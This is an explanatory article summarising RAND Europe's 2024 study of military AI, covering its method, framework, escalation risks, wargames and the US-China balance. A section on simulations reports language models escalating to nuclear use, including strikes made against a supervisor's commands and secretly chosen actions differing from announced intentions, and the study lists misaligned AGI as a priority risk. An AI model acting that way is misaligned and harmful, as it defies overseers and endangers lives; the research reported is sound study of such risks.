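# RAND Europe's 2024 study of military AI and strategic competition

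## How the study was made and how it sorts the effects of military AI

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns from data, to sort intelligence reports, predict engine failures, plan deliveries, pick out targets and steer drones. "Military AI" covers all of these uses, by both states and armed groups. Public debate about it mostly concerns particular weapons and battles, and less often the strategic level, meaning national goals, alliances, deterrence, and war or peace. In *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, Black, Eken and colleagues (2024) tried to map the effects of military AI at that level for the British government.

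Britain's Ministry of Defence, through its Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office jointly commissioned the study from RAND Europe in March 2024. RAND Europe is the European arm of RAND, a non-profit research institute that has studied military uses of AI since the 1950s and helped to develop the theory of nuclear deterrence. James Black led the study, which has eleven authors, and the team had four weeks to complete it. RAND published the technical report on 6 September 2024 with a shorter summary for decision makers. The British government published the technical report on its own website as an independent report on 8 October.

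The sponsors thought that existing research had left a gap because most of it dealt with tactics or with non-military subjects such as AI safety. Black and colleagues described a debate stuck on two extremes. One was lethal autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human decision each time. The other was threats to human survival, either from AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks or from AI combined with nuclear or biological weapons. They considered both subjects important but complained that duller matters, such as procurement, logistics and personnel management, got little attention, as did indirect effects that might take years to appear.

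The ministries also wanted material for the UK's diplomacy on military AI, as the country's Defence AI Strategy of June 2022 aimed to shape how the technology develops around the world. The study therefore examines both the risks to everyone and how a country like the UK might gain an advantage.

### Four weeks of reading and interviews

The study drew mainly on documents and conversations. RAND's in-house library used keyword searches to compile a longlist of 1,500 academic papers and policy reports. The researchers cut this to about 200 and collected the same kinds of information from each: the strategic effects of military AI, regulatory frameworks, national approaches, and ways to reduce the risks. The countries they covered were Australia, China, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They also read about how governments had handled nuclear, chemical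 and biological weapons, climate change and outer space.

The study was a narrative review, in which researchers select and summarise sources largely by judgement. In a systematic review, they would set rules in advance for which sources to include and usually grade the quality of each one. Black and colleagues said they chose the less demanding method because their time and resources were limited.

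Alongside the reading, the team interviewed 54 people online, some of them together, in sessions of up to an hour. The interviewers had a set list of questions but could ask follow-ups. The team also drew on seven workshops or webinars and on two parliamentary inquiries then under way. A House of Commons committee was examining how the government was carrying out its Defence AI Strategy, and a House of Lords committee was examining the lessons of the war in Ukraine.

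The study's 54 interviewees came disproportionately from the British state and its suppliers. Eight worked for the two ministries that had commissioned the study, and eleven more for other British government or army bodies, including four at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Thirteen worked for companies, several of which sell AI to armed forces, including Adarga, with six interviewees, and Palantir, with two. A few came from American and European research institutes, one from a NATO centre and one from a United Nations institute, but none from a Chinese or Russian institution. The researchers read about Chinese and Russian approaches, but much of the study concerns how rivals might misread one another, and the interviews could provide only one side's impressions of that.

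Members of the team also contributed to some of the study's other evidence. RAND and the Swedish Defence Research Agency co-hosted one of the seven workshops, and Black spoke at two more. He also gave oral evidence to both parliamentary inquiries, and Jouan, Palicka and Black prepared written evidence for Parliament on AI capacity and expertise in UK defence. The workshops and inquiries were therefore not fully independent checks on what the team already thought, though none of this is improper and it is probably hard to avoid in a small field. The sponsors commented on the framework as it developed and reviewed the draft, as did two quality reviewers inside RAND.

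This design can show which effects specialists find plausible and where they disagree, but not how large the effects are or how often they occur, because the team did not measure any effects. The study is also an imprecise record of opinion, since Black and colleagues usually attribute a view to "literature and interviews" without saying how many people held it. They called their findings tentative and wrote that in many cases "uncertainty" would be a better word than "risk", because there was a lot of hype about military AI and comparatively little hard evidence.

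The researchers ran no scenarios or wargames. They also did not forecast how AI would develop, on the grounds that such predictions "are likely to be wrong". They list scenario analysis and wargaming at the end of the report, among the subjects for later research. The possible crises and chains of consequences they describe are illustrations of their arguments and should carry no more weight than those arguments do.

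### The framework

The team spent the four weeks mainly on producing a scheme for sorting the effects of military AI. They had looked for an existing one and found none that was comprehensive or widely accepted. They wanted a scheme that people without technical training could use and that would outlast any one type of system, such as the large language models behind chatbots. They also wanted its categories to overlap as little as possible.

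Black and colleagues make two assumptions about AI. The first is that AI is a set of general-purpose technologies that private companies develop mainly for civilian customers and that spread into almost every activity, as electricity and the combustion engine did. The second is that its effects depend as much on the people and organisations that use it as on the software. An army with poor data and slow purchasing rules, for example, may get little from an excellent model.

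The study first looks at effects at the national level, where a single state (or another actor) competes against rivals. It defines strategic advantage as a position in which one actor is more likely than others to achieve its aims in a contest, crisis or conflict, a definition adapted from earlier work for the Ministry of Defence. It divides the sources of this advantage into potential and propensity. Potential is an actor's raw resources, such as its population, economy and geography. Propensity is its ability to turn those resources into results, which depends on how well its government works and how dynamic its industry, universities and wider society are.

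The distinction matters because a state with fewer resources can achieve more if it converts a larger share of them into results. In an example invented for this report, a state with resources of 100 that converts 50% of them gets 50, while a state with resources of 60 that converts 90% gets 54.

AI could change either number. If it added a tenth to the first state's resources, that state would get 110 × 0.5 = 55. If it instead raised the conversion rate from 50% to 55%, the state would get 100 × 0.55 = 55. Either change would be enough to overtake the second state. The first state could in principle reach 100 by running its institutions better, while the second can never get more than 60 that way.

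Black and colleagues attach no numbers to either quantity. They also separate both from performance, which is how an actor does in a particular contest. Luck and other actors' choices affect performance, so a state can have plenty of resources, use them well and still lose.

Under potential, the framework covers effects on society, the economy, the defence enterprise (the ministry, the armed forces and the arms industry) and military capability. It divides capability into the nine headings the Ministry of Defence uses, including training, equipment, logistics and the ability to operate with allies. An AI tool that keeps more vehicles ready for use by predicting faults belongs here, as does a shortage of skilled staff that stops a ministry from adopting such tools.

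Propensity covers the cycle of making a strategy, coordinating the people who carry it out, implementing it, and sending signals to other states while reading theirs. AI might help planners test a strategy against a simulated opponent before they commit to it. It might also give them wrong answers that appear certain, which they could trust too much. Implementation spans diplomacy, information, military force and economic policy, so the framework includes non-military uses of AI, such as a finance ministry using it to enforce sanctions.

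In several of the national-level tables, the authors sort effects into opportunities, risks and open questions. The same area can contain both opportunities and risks. Under the economy, for instance, they list the possibility that AI could help emerging economies grow and lift millions of people out of poverty, but also that automation could remove the advantage of cheap labour on which those economies rely. They do not say which is likelier. The framework lists what might happen, usually without a verdict on individual entries.

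The next level is the international system, where the authors distinguish three ways in which AI could bring about change:

- It could alter who the important actors are, for example by giving AI companies influence that once belonged to states.
- It could alter the institutions, laws and norms that govern them.
- It could alter how they deal with one another, including how hard they compete.

To judge how military AI affects competition between states, Black and colleagues used a list of factors that earlier RAND researchers had found to intensify or moderate such competition. One moderating factor is economic interdependence. At the time of the study, the American and Chinese AI industries still shared money, talent and computing hardware, but they were becoming less connected. After going through the whole list, Black and colleagues judged the net effect of AI on competition to be uncertain.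 They also point out that rivalry among states continues, unlike a battle or a trade negotiation, which has an end and a winner, so an early gain may look quite different later.

The framework then follows military AI through the range of relations between states. It starts with alliances and help for partners' armed forces, then moves to resilience against emergencies and to hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage or disinformation. It goes on to deterrence, crisis management, conventional war and nuclear war, and ends with peacemaking and reconstruction. The study deliberately includes peaceful activities, which brings in uses that seldom come up in debates about military AI, such as the United Nations' digital dialogues with people in Libya, which used AI to look for common ground between opposing groups.

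Finally, the study sorts effects by type of actor. It distinguishes superpowers (the United States and China) from middle powers such as the UK and from small states, and democracies from authoritarian governments. It considers companies, violent extremists, organised criminals and non-governmental organisations separately. The same system can have different implications for each actor. For example, a superpower may worry that cheap drones help weaker opponents close the gap, while those opponents would want the drones for that reason.

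Although the study tries to keep its categories separate, many effects fall under several at once. Deepfakes, or convincing fake videos, for example, appear at the national level as a threat to public trust and financial markets. They also appear under hostile acts short of war, where a government might use them to manufacture evidence for a legal claim, and under deterrence. Counting entries therefore would not show the overall balance of risk and opportunity.

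Black and colleagues accept that the levels interact, and they sketch loops in which one effect feeds the next. In one, weak growth limits British spending on AI and authoritarian states take the lead. Disinformation then unsettles British politics and markets, and the turmoil hampers action on climate change. Climate change drives conflict and migration, which disrupt supply chains and, presumably, hold back growth again. Black and colleagues call such loops illustrative and simplified, and they don't estimate how strong any link is. The combined effect of five or six weak links may be very small. They recommend mapping these connections properly in later work. Black's *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) returns to the strategic level using systems thinking.

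### Choosing ten priorities

The catalogue is too broad for a government to know where to start, so the team picked out ten issues for urgent attention. They first considered two ways of ranking them. A risk-based method multiplies the probability of an event by its impact. This works when both are reasonably well known, but the team thought they were not for military AI. They saw more promise in methods that minimise regret across a wide range of plausible futures.

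Regret, in this sense, is the gap between what a choice yields and what the best available choice would have yielded in the same future. Suppose, for example, that a ministry can field an AI system at once or test it for longer first.

| | System proves reliable | System proves brittle | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field at once | 10 | −20 | 20 |
| Test first | 6 | 0 | 4 |

If the ministry multiplies probability by impact, fielding the system immediately is better only when the chance that it is reliable exceeds five in six, and nobody knows that chance. If the ministry instead minimises its largest regret, it tests first. This method requires a list of possible futures and a value for each outcome, but no probabilities.

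Black and colleagues said an analysis of this kind was beyond the scope of a short study. They instead chose their ten issues by judging which themes stood out in the interviews and the literature. An issue qualified if experts thought it could do significant or severe harm to national interests in the short to medium term. It also qualified if the harm might be catastrophic but distant, as long as an effective international response would take so long to build that work had to begin now. The team declined to estimate how likely any of these harms were.

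The study uses three grades of severity. "Significant" means that an issue could put a state at a disadvantage in competition below the level of open war, "severe" that it could do so in a conventional war, and "catastrophic" that it could lead to catastrophe or threaten human existence. The lower two grades describe the kind of contest in which a state would suffer, not how much it would suffer, so a long peacetime recession has no obvious place above "significant", however much harm it does.

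The ten issues, arranged by their place in the framework, are these:

| Part of the framework | Priority issues |
|---|---|
| National level | Economic disruption and economic warfare; manipulation of information, for example with deepfakes; changes in the productivity of defence and in the size and lethality of forces |
| International level, by type of actor | Erosion of the rules-based international order and its institutions; repression with the help of AI, and the export of the tools for it; stronger non-state actors, for example with biological weapons |
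| International level, by type of conflict | Changes in the offence–defence balance (whether attacking or defending is easier); effects on escalation; effects on nuclear weapons |
| Wider trend | Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across a broad range of tasks, and the chance that its goals conflict with human ones |

The last issue is contentious and not exclusively military, but the authors added it because it was so prominent in debate. They stressed that many of the ten issues could prove to be opportunities, depending on how quickly and how well states adapt. More productive armed forces, for instance, benefit the state that has them.

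Of the ten, RAND Europe singled out four groups as the most pressing. The first was the manipulation of information, which could mislead military leaders in a crisis and damage politics and the economy. The second was the strengthening of non-state actors. The third combined the offence–defence balance, escalation and nuclear deterrence, because a change in one affects the others. The fourth was the safety and security risk from any future AGI, which RAND Europe described in 2024 as largely theoretical.

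The top four groups include nuclear war, biological weapons and AGI, but not procurement and logistics, which is slightly odd for a study that began by objecting to the attention given to threats to human survival. The way the team chose the groups probably explains much of this. They looked for what worried experts most, in a literature that by their own account leaned towards these subjects. They also left out likelihood, so a smaller but much more likely harm could not displace a remote catastrophe.

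## How military AI could escalate a crisis

Black and colleagues found that military AI's effect on deterrence was among the most hotly debated subjects in their reading and interviews. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making the likely costs outweigh the gains. It depends on each side reading the other roughly correctly. Black and colleagues describe two states that know their own aims and weaknesses imperfectly, know their rival's even less well, and must infer each other's plans from signals. AI adds machines to the decision-making on both sides. This could turn a crisis into a war that neither side intended, though for most of the ways this might happen, there is a corresponding way AI could make war less likely.

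### Less time, and the fear of a first strike

Software can make some decisions much faster than a person or a cabinet can. If one state automates more of its planning and targeting, its rival has less time to decide how to respond. A government that does not know how far its opponent has automated may also hurry as a precaution. Crisis managers usually try to slow down military movements so that leaders can assess the situation and diplomats can talk. Fast AI-driven operations could conflict with that practice.

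AI could also give leaders more time, because early-warning software might detect preparations for an attack sooner. Some advocates add that software does not get tired or emotional, so people working with it might judge better when to escalate and when to back down.

Haste is most dangerous when a state also fears that its rival could disarm it. If AI made attacks more accurate and lethal, a single strike might destroy a country's leadership and weapons before it could respond. A government that expects this may decide to "use it or lose it", firing its own weapons while it still has them. The study's central claim here is that this could happen even if AI has not shifted the offence–defence balance towards the attacker, as long as one government believes it has.

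To illustrate with an example that is not from the study, suppose a government expects to lose 40 if it strikes first. If it waits, it loses nothing when the rival holds back and L when the rival attacks. The government thinks the rival will attack with probability p, so its expected loss from waiting is p × L, and it strikes when p × L exceeds 40.

If the government expects to lose L = 50 in an attack, it strikes only when p, the chance of attack, is above 40/50 = 0.8. Suppose its analysts then report that the rival's new AI targeting system would double the damage. L rises to 100 and the threshold falls to 0.4. A government that puts the chance of attack at 50% would have waited before the report but strikes after it. The government acts on the loss it expects, so it strikes even if the rival's system does not work.

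Overconfidence in one's own technology has a similar effect. Black and colleagues warn that states may overestimate AI that has had more publicity than testing. If the government thought its own AI would cut the cost of striking first from 40 to 20, the threshold would fall to 0.4 with L still at 50. Better warning could instead raise the threshold. If it let the government protect enough of its forces to cut L from 100 to 60, the threshold would rise from 0.4 to about 0.67.

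The example leaves out how the rival might react. A rival that sees the threshold fall has more reason to expect an attack, and so to strike first. The example also leaves out other options that governments have if there is time, such as dispersing forces or calling the other side. The logic is sound, but it does not show how often governments would be confident enough in such beliefs to act on them. Black and colleagues offer little on that question beyond a brief mention of wargames, by RAND and others, in which crises escalated quickly once players feared that AI gave their opponent a decisive advantage.

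### What rivals cannot see and leaders cannot trust

False beliefs about a rival's AI are hard to correct. An outside observer can see a drone or a command post but cannot easily tell whether a person must approve each attack, can only interrupt it, or has no part in it. Even a correct assessment may become outdated, since the operator can change the level of autonomy with a software update. A state must also reveal a capability for it to deter rivals, but doing so helps them find a countermeasure.

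Public writing on military AI does not help much. Black and colleagues noticed that American, Chinese and Russian authors often warn that their own country is falling behind, and sometimes take the other countries' boasts at face value. They expected intelligence agencies to have a more nuanced view. AI might improve that view by helping analysts model how rival leaders think and who influences them.

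A convincing deepfake might start a confrontation over something that never happened. Leaders who know that fakes are common might also distrust genuine reports during a crisis and rely on instinct instead. But AI can help analysts check claims against commercial satellite images and other open sources, which lets a government show who carried out an attack without exposing its spies. Britain and the United States used declassified and open-source intelligence this way in 2022 to expose planned Russian "false flag" attacks in Ukraine, although Black and colleagues do not credit AI with that success.

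### War that seems cheaper

Leaders may be more willing to fight if they expect to lose machines instead of soldiers. Some of the experts behind the study also feared that AI would give decisions about war a "superficial rationality", making the outcome look more predictable than it is.

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* uses a game-theoretic model to examine how autonomous weapons could affect a confrontation between major powers over a third country. In the model, these weapons could make war more likely by improving the prospects of success, reducing the economic costs of war and increasing its political benefits. The author treats each of these as a marginal incentive that is not guaranteed. Cheaper and faster forces can also strengthen deterrence, because a threat to respond is more believable when responding costs less.

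### Nuclear forces and their command

Nuclear deterrence depends largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines are useful for this because they are hard to find. If AI made them easier to find, a country that relies on them might fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to fire early in a crisis. Black and colleagues do not say how well AI can detect submarines, but a country's belief that its submarines can be found could create the same pressure, even if the belief is wrong.

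RAND Europe's researchers also worry about nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and systems that states use to warn, direct and restrain their nuclear forces. An AI model inside such a system could make errors, and an enemy could deceive it. Even if states keep AI out of the launch decision, using it for early warning, for target identification or to help conventional weapons hit nuclear forces may still reduce leaders' confidence that those forces would survive.

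States that doubt their forces would survive an attack may be the most willing to automate them. One option is a "dead hand", a system that can launch a retaliatory strike even if an attack has killed the leadership. This might discourage an attack by making retaliation more certain, but it would also leave fewer chances to stop a mistaken launch. AI could also reduce human error in warning systems and improve checks on arms control agreements, though those checks would require rivals to share sensitive information.

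Black and colleagues leave open whether military AI would make escalation more likely overall, because the same capability can have opposite effects. For example, AI might help a state understand its rival while making the state itself harder to understand. The result also depends on how governments use the technology and on tensions that have little to do with AI, such as those over Taiwan. Some of the experts hoped that a shared fear of accidental war would push rivals to cooperate.

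### A wargame with autonomous weapons

One wargame described in the study's references shows how a few of these mechanisms might work together. Wong and colleagues described it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020). The game was set in a future East Asia where China, the United States and Japan had all deployed many autonomous systems. Junichi Fukuda recounted the moves in a December 2020 article for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation.

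In the game, China's AI directed a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side could see no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, China shot down their unmanned aircraft. Japan and the United States then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets. The American side would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

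RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. Fukuda puts more weight on the opacity of the machines' decisions and the low psychological barrier to attacking unmanned craft. His account supports the worries about opacity and about war becoming easier to start, but does not mention a disarming first strike. Players also used autonomy settings to signal resolve. Japan and the United States set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy during an exercise, but China only watched.

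In the wargame, the American and Japanese side mostly left decisions to people and exposed machines to danger, while China did the reverse. RAND judged the American and Japanese approach less likely to cause escalation, but that approach also let China choose when to escalate. This was only one game, and Fukuda cautions that the results of wargames depend on who plays. Real officials may also be more careful than the players. Harvard's Belfer Center judged that the United States would be unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, because of the risk of escalation and because advanced models are opaque.

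### Language models in nuclear games

Researchers have also begun to let language models make the decisions in simulations. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an early experiment in which Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of eight nations for 14 simulated days, with 27 actions to choose from. All five models were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with 12 newer models that had similar results, including nuclear strikes that went against a supervisor's commands. Better reasoning did not reduce the risks.

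Kenneth Payne of King's College London, whom the RAND Europe team interviewed in March 2024, built a more elaborate game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers modelled loosely on the Cold War superpowers. The models played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The software randomly replaced some actions with more aggressive ones, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

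At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options involving concession or surrender. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, in a scenario about the fear of a first strike, and the other two times accidents intensified GPT-5.2's nuclear moves. Accidents and misreadings mattered in the games much as Black and colleagues feared, but Payne set the accident rate himself, at 5–15% for each nuclear-level action.

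GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. The models went through the same steps of reflection every turn, so this is not evidence that having less time to decide is dangerous. The deadlines made losing final at a known date, which is closer to "use it or lose it". They also came with different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

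The game's rules probably explain some of the aggression. After each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made concessions while its opponent kept escalating would usually lose territory, so the absence of concessions is less surprising and is weak evidence of how the same models would behave under other rules.

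*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much more restraint. It tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. They recommended using nuclear force in under 2% of answers, but threatening it in 8–22%, depending on the model.

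Part of the difference from Payne's results comes from how nuclear use was counted. Payne counted the games that included it, and games averaged about 16 turns, or about 32 choices between the two players. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 48% of games (1 − 0.98³²) would include it. That is half the rate Payne found, so the design of the game must matter as well.

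Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, shows how much design can matter. Nine models advised a country that could destroy a rival with no possibility of retaliation, and the prompt said that its leaders expected to win. Some models launched almost every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs when its side was already winning, but never did so when the prompt was in Japanese. All three recent experiments included GPT-5.2, which allows a rough comparison:

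| Experiment | Situation | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation to a real nuclear-armed state | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Game with no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Game with a deadline | Every game |
| Touchent | One move, with victory certain and no retaliation | 93–100% of runs |

None of this shows how a government would behave. A language model has no citizens to lose or allies to consult, and Payne suggests that it may lack the fear that helped restrain leaders in past crises. Its choices may also reflect the Cold War strategic writing in its training data. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', but they cite an earlier US–China wargame in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

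The experiments are more useful as a warning about AI advisers. Most nuclear-armed states have said people will keep control of nuclear weapons, but those people may still read advice from a model. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An official who asked only once would not see this inconsistency.

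Models also responded differently depending on which state they advised, choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* describes an earlier test in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some such differences may reflect real doctrine, so they do not call them bias.

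### New dangers or more room for error

Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, questions whether AI creates a new kind of danger. She wrote the report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, in partnership with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. She argues that military AI has much the same vulnerabilities as other computer systems, though the consequences grow as armed forces depend more on it. She also argues that using AI does not by itself raise or lower the threshold for nuclear war, because governments respond to an attack's targets, damage and casualties.

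Her evidence comes from interviews, scenarios and a closed workshop in Washington, where participants considered an imaginary attack on the Baltic region by large numbers of AI-enabled drones. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming, and thought that using a nuclear weapon to disable the drones' electronics would be politically unacceptable. The RAND wargame fits her argument fairly well, since its most violent exchange followed the first deaths.

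Kunertova accepts that AI leaves more room for human error. Faster operations give people less time to think, and poor data can confuse commanders further. In complex systems, an ordinary failure may also be hard to distinguish from enemy interference. In one of her scenarios, countries race for "phantom AI advantages" that destabilise international security, which is close to the study's claim that belief in an advantage is enough to cause instability. Black and colleagues likewise describe people who hurry, guess wrongly or trust the wrong report. The remaining disagreement is whether such errors could start a war before any attack has done damage. The workshop did not test this because its question was how to respond to an attack already under way.

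Recent wars are also a poor guide to whether AI would start a war between nuclear powers, because they mostly show how it affects fighting that has already begun. Armed forces have begun to use AI in targeting, and Black and colleagues point to unprecedented numbers of uncrewed systems in Ukraine, Gaza and the Red Sea. The war in Ukraine does show one relevant pressure towards autonomy. Jamming and communications blackouts can cut a drone off from its operator, which gives armed forces a reason to let drones act alone. Rivals find this kind of autonomy the hardest to judge from outside.

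## Who gains and who loses power

In a crisis, a government's mistaken belief about a rival's AI can do as much harm as a correct one, but over several years it matters more who has the technology and can use it. Black and colleagues considered this for each type of actor. They did not rank countries' military AI programmes, because much of the work is secret and governments tend to boast about the rest. Most of their evidence concerns civilian AI, an imperfect guide to military strength.

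### The United States and China

Black and colleagues thought the United States had a substantial lead in 2024. Talent and capital flowed to Silicon Valley, and American firms had good access to computing. The country also had strong universities, many of the leading AI companies, and specialist defence firms such as Anduril and Shield AI.

Many trends nevertheless favoured China. Its government named AI a strategic technology in 2017 and can legally compel private firms to support state goals, including military ones. Chinese researchers had published more AI papers than American researchers since 2006. American papers attracted 70% more citations on average, so China needed 1.7 times as many papers to match the American citation total, which it overtook in 2020.

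China's power to direct firms may be less useful than it sounds. Chinese commentators have complained that "military-civil fusion", the policy of drawing civilian industry into military work, is progressing slowly. Black and colleagues considered it far less seamless than many foreigners feared. They also wondered whether highly centralised governments would let AI into their decision-making, since dictatorships tend to discourage facts that contradict the official line.

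Both countries fear falling behind, and each side's greatest concern is that the other's AI could decide a conflict, such as a war over Taiwan. Some of the study's experts still rejected the phrase "arms race" as more polemical than descriptive, partly because the two countries' AI sectors were still deeply linked. They also worried that the phrase could feed a security dilemma, in which each side arms itself for protection and thereby alarms the other. Both governments have put up more barriers since 2024, which weakens the objection about links between the sectors, but the concern about a security dilemma applies however much the two countries trade.

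### The American lead since 2024

By early 2026 the gap between the best public American and Chinese models had almost disappeared. Fortune (2026) reported results from Stanford University's annual AI Index, which used ratings from Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. In May 2023 the best American model had over 1,300 points and the best Chinese model under 1,000. By March 2026 the American lead was 2.7%, according to MeriTalk (2026), and the two countries had traded first place several times since early 2025.

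The percentage is hard to interpret, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink it without changing how the models compare. Converting the gap into expected wins is more useful. On a scale of this kind, people should prefer the leader's answer with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the lead in points. A 300-point lead gives about 85%. If the top rating is 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, which gives about 56%.

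Later reports differ on whether China is closing the AI gap with the US. ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S*, named Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba as the companies behind the advance. In October the state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put the gap at around 3%. But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. None of these comparisons includes the stronger models that leading labs have not released.

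The United States is much further ahead in money and computing. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, although these figures exclude Chinese state spending. The United States also has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. However, the number of AI specialists moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017. The RAND study's description of a substantial lead now fits American capital and computing better than public models or talent.

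A country can also lead in AI before its military does. Annett and Giordano (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, thinks the department has made too little use of AI. In the RAND study's terms, the United States has potential that its armed forces have not yet turned into results.

Black and colleagues also repeated a forecast that China would overtake the United States by 2025 in its share of the top 1% of most-cited AI papers. A machine-written digest from Caixin Global (2026) puts China's share of "top papers" at 41%, which fits the forecast but does not confirm it, since the American share could be larger. The digest draws on Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which also ranks countries by the 100 most-cited papers, a much smaller group than the top 1%.

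### Controls on chips and models

The United States and China now each restrict what the other can obtain. The study names the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 as the main American step to limit China's access to semiconductors. That law mostly subsidises chip-making in the United States, while separate Commerce Department rules limit exports.

Chinese companies got around those rules by using Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this practice. Advanced chips now require a licence if they go into data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cited unnamed sources saying that Moonshot AI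 expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

China proposed controls of its own on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne (2026), in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, describes a draft list of 23 technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases.

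The American rule seems more likely to affect the balance between the two countries soon, because it limits something China needs to build AI, while the Chinese draft limits what China sells. The American rule also gives Chinese firms more reason to design their own chips and get more out of each one. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts thought Chinese firms already favoured efficiency over raw computing power, and they left open which approach would produce better models.

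### Middle powers

Middle powers can be in an awkward position. The UK, for example, is too small to develop every kind of AI its armed forces might want, but large enough to expect a say in how others use the technology.

The UK ranked fourth in the Global AI Index that Black and colleagues reproduced, behind the United States, China and Singapore. It came fifth for talent but 24th for infrastructure and 40th for its operating environment. British AI companies also struggle to raise the money to grow without selling themselves to foreign investors or technology giants, as DeepMind did to Google. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool placed the UK fifth in late 2025, but far behind the United States, with a score of about 17 against 79.

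Buying American technology fills some of the gaps, but the United States has historically kept its best systems from many NATO allies for fear of leaks. The UK has better access than most through AUKUS, its defence partnership with Australia and the United States, but it still risks depending on a few foreign suppliers for software that needs constant updates. National alternatives would reduce this dependence but could cost more and work less well.

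Black and colleagues worry that countries like the UK could lose out whether or not the US and China agree on rules for AI. If the superpowers agree, they could impose an arrangement that does not suit anyone else. If they don't, a trade war could disrupt supplies of chips and rare earths, and other countries might have to choose between incompatible American and Chinese systems. American forces could also turn further towards Asia and develop AI for air and naval war with China, while European armies would need it for a land war with Russia. The November chip rule is a small example of this exposure, since it affects data centres in third countries that had no part in writing it.

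One response is to specialise and work in small groups of states, such as the British-led Joint Expeditionary Force of northern European countries. Another is to act as an "honest broker" between the superpowers. The UK wants influence over the rules partly because it cannot control the technology, and Black and colleagues saw a chance for it to play this role. But they also thought that international efforts to make military AI safer were unlikely to last without both superpowers, which can control the technology.

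### Small states

Black and colleagues were more hopeful about some small states. Software depends less on soldiers and territory than traditional military power does, so a small country can gain more from AI than its size suggests. Their examples were Singapore, Israel, Switzerland, Finland and the Netherlands, which have developed specialised strengths and close ties between government, universities and industry.

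A small state's military needs may also be simpler. A country that mainly has to defend its own territory can design AI for that one purpose, as Israel has done with air defence. A larger power that sends forces abroad has to spread its money and specialists over many more situations.

The index is weaker evidence for this than it seems. One of its measures is "intensity", or AI capacity relative to population or economic output, and Singapore, Israel, Switzerland and Finland ranked first to fourth on it. A high intensity score raises a small country's overall rank, even though a war may depend on total capacity. The index also covers AI in general rather than military AI.

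Since 2024, countries that cannot build powerful models have gained easier access to them. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* notes that leading AI companies have dropped their bans on military use, which lets smaller states license their models. But a licence also gives the supplier some power over its customer. Small states have more trouble recovering from a bad choice, and specializing in a niche can also put them in danger. Taiwan makes chips on which much of the world's AI relies, so other countries have a large stake in who controls the island.

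### Why a lead may not last

Black and colleagues doubted that any of these advantages would be decisive for long. They observed that Western strategists tend to put more faith in technology than Russian, Chinese or Iranian strategists, who give more weight to political will and indirect methods. They wrote that the United States and the UK had clear technological superiority in every war they fought since 1945, and won most of the battles but not all of the wars.

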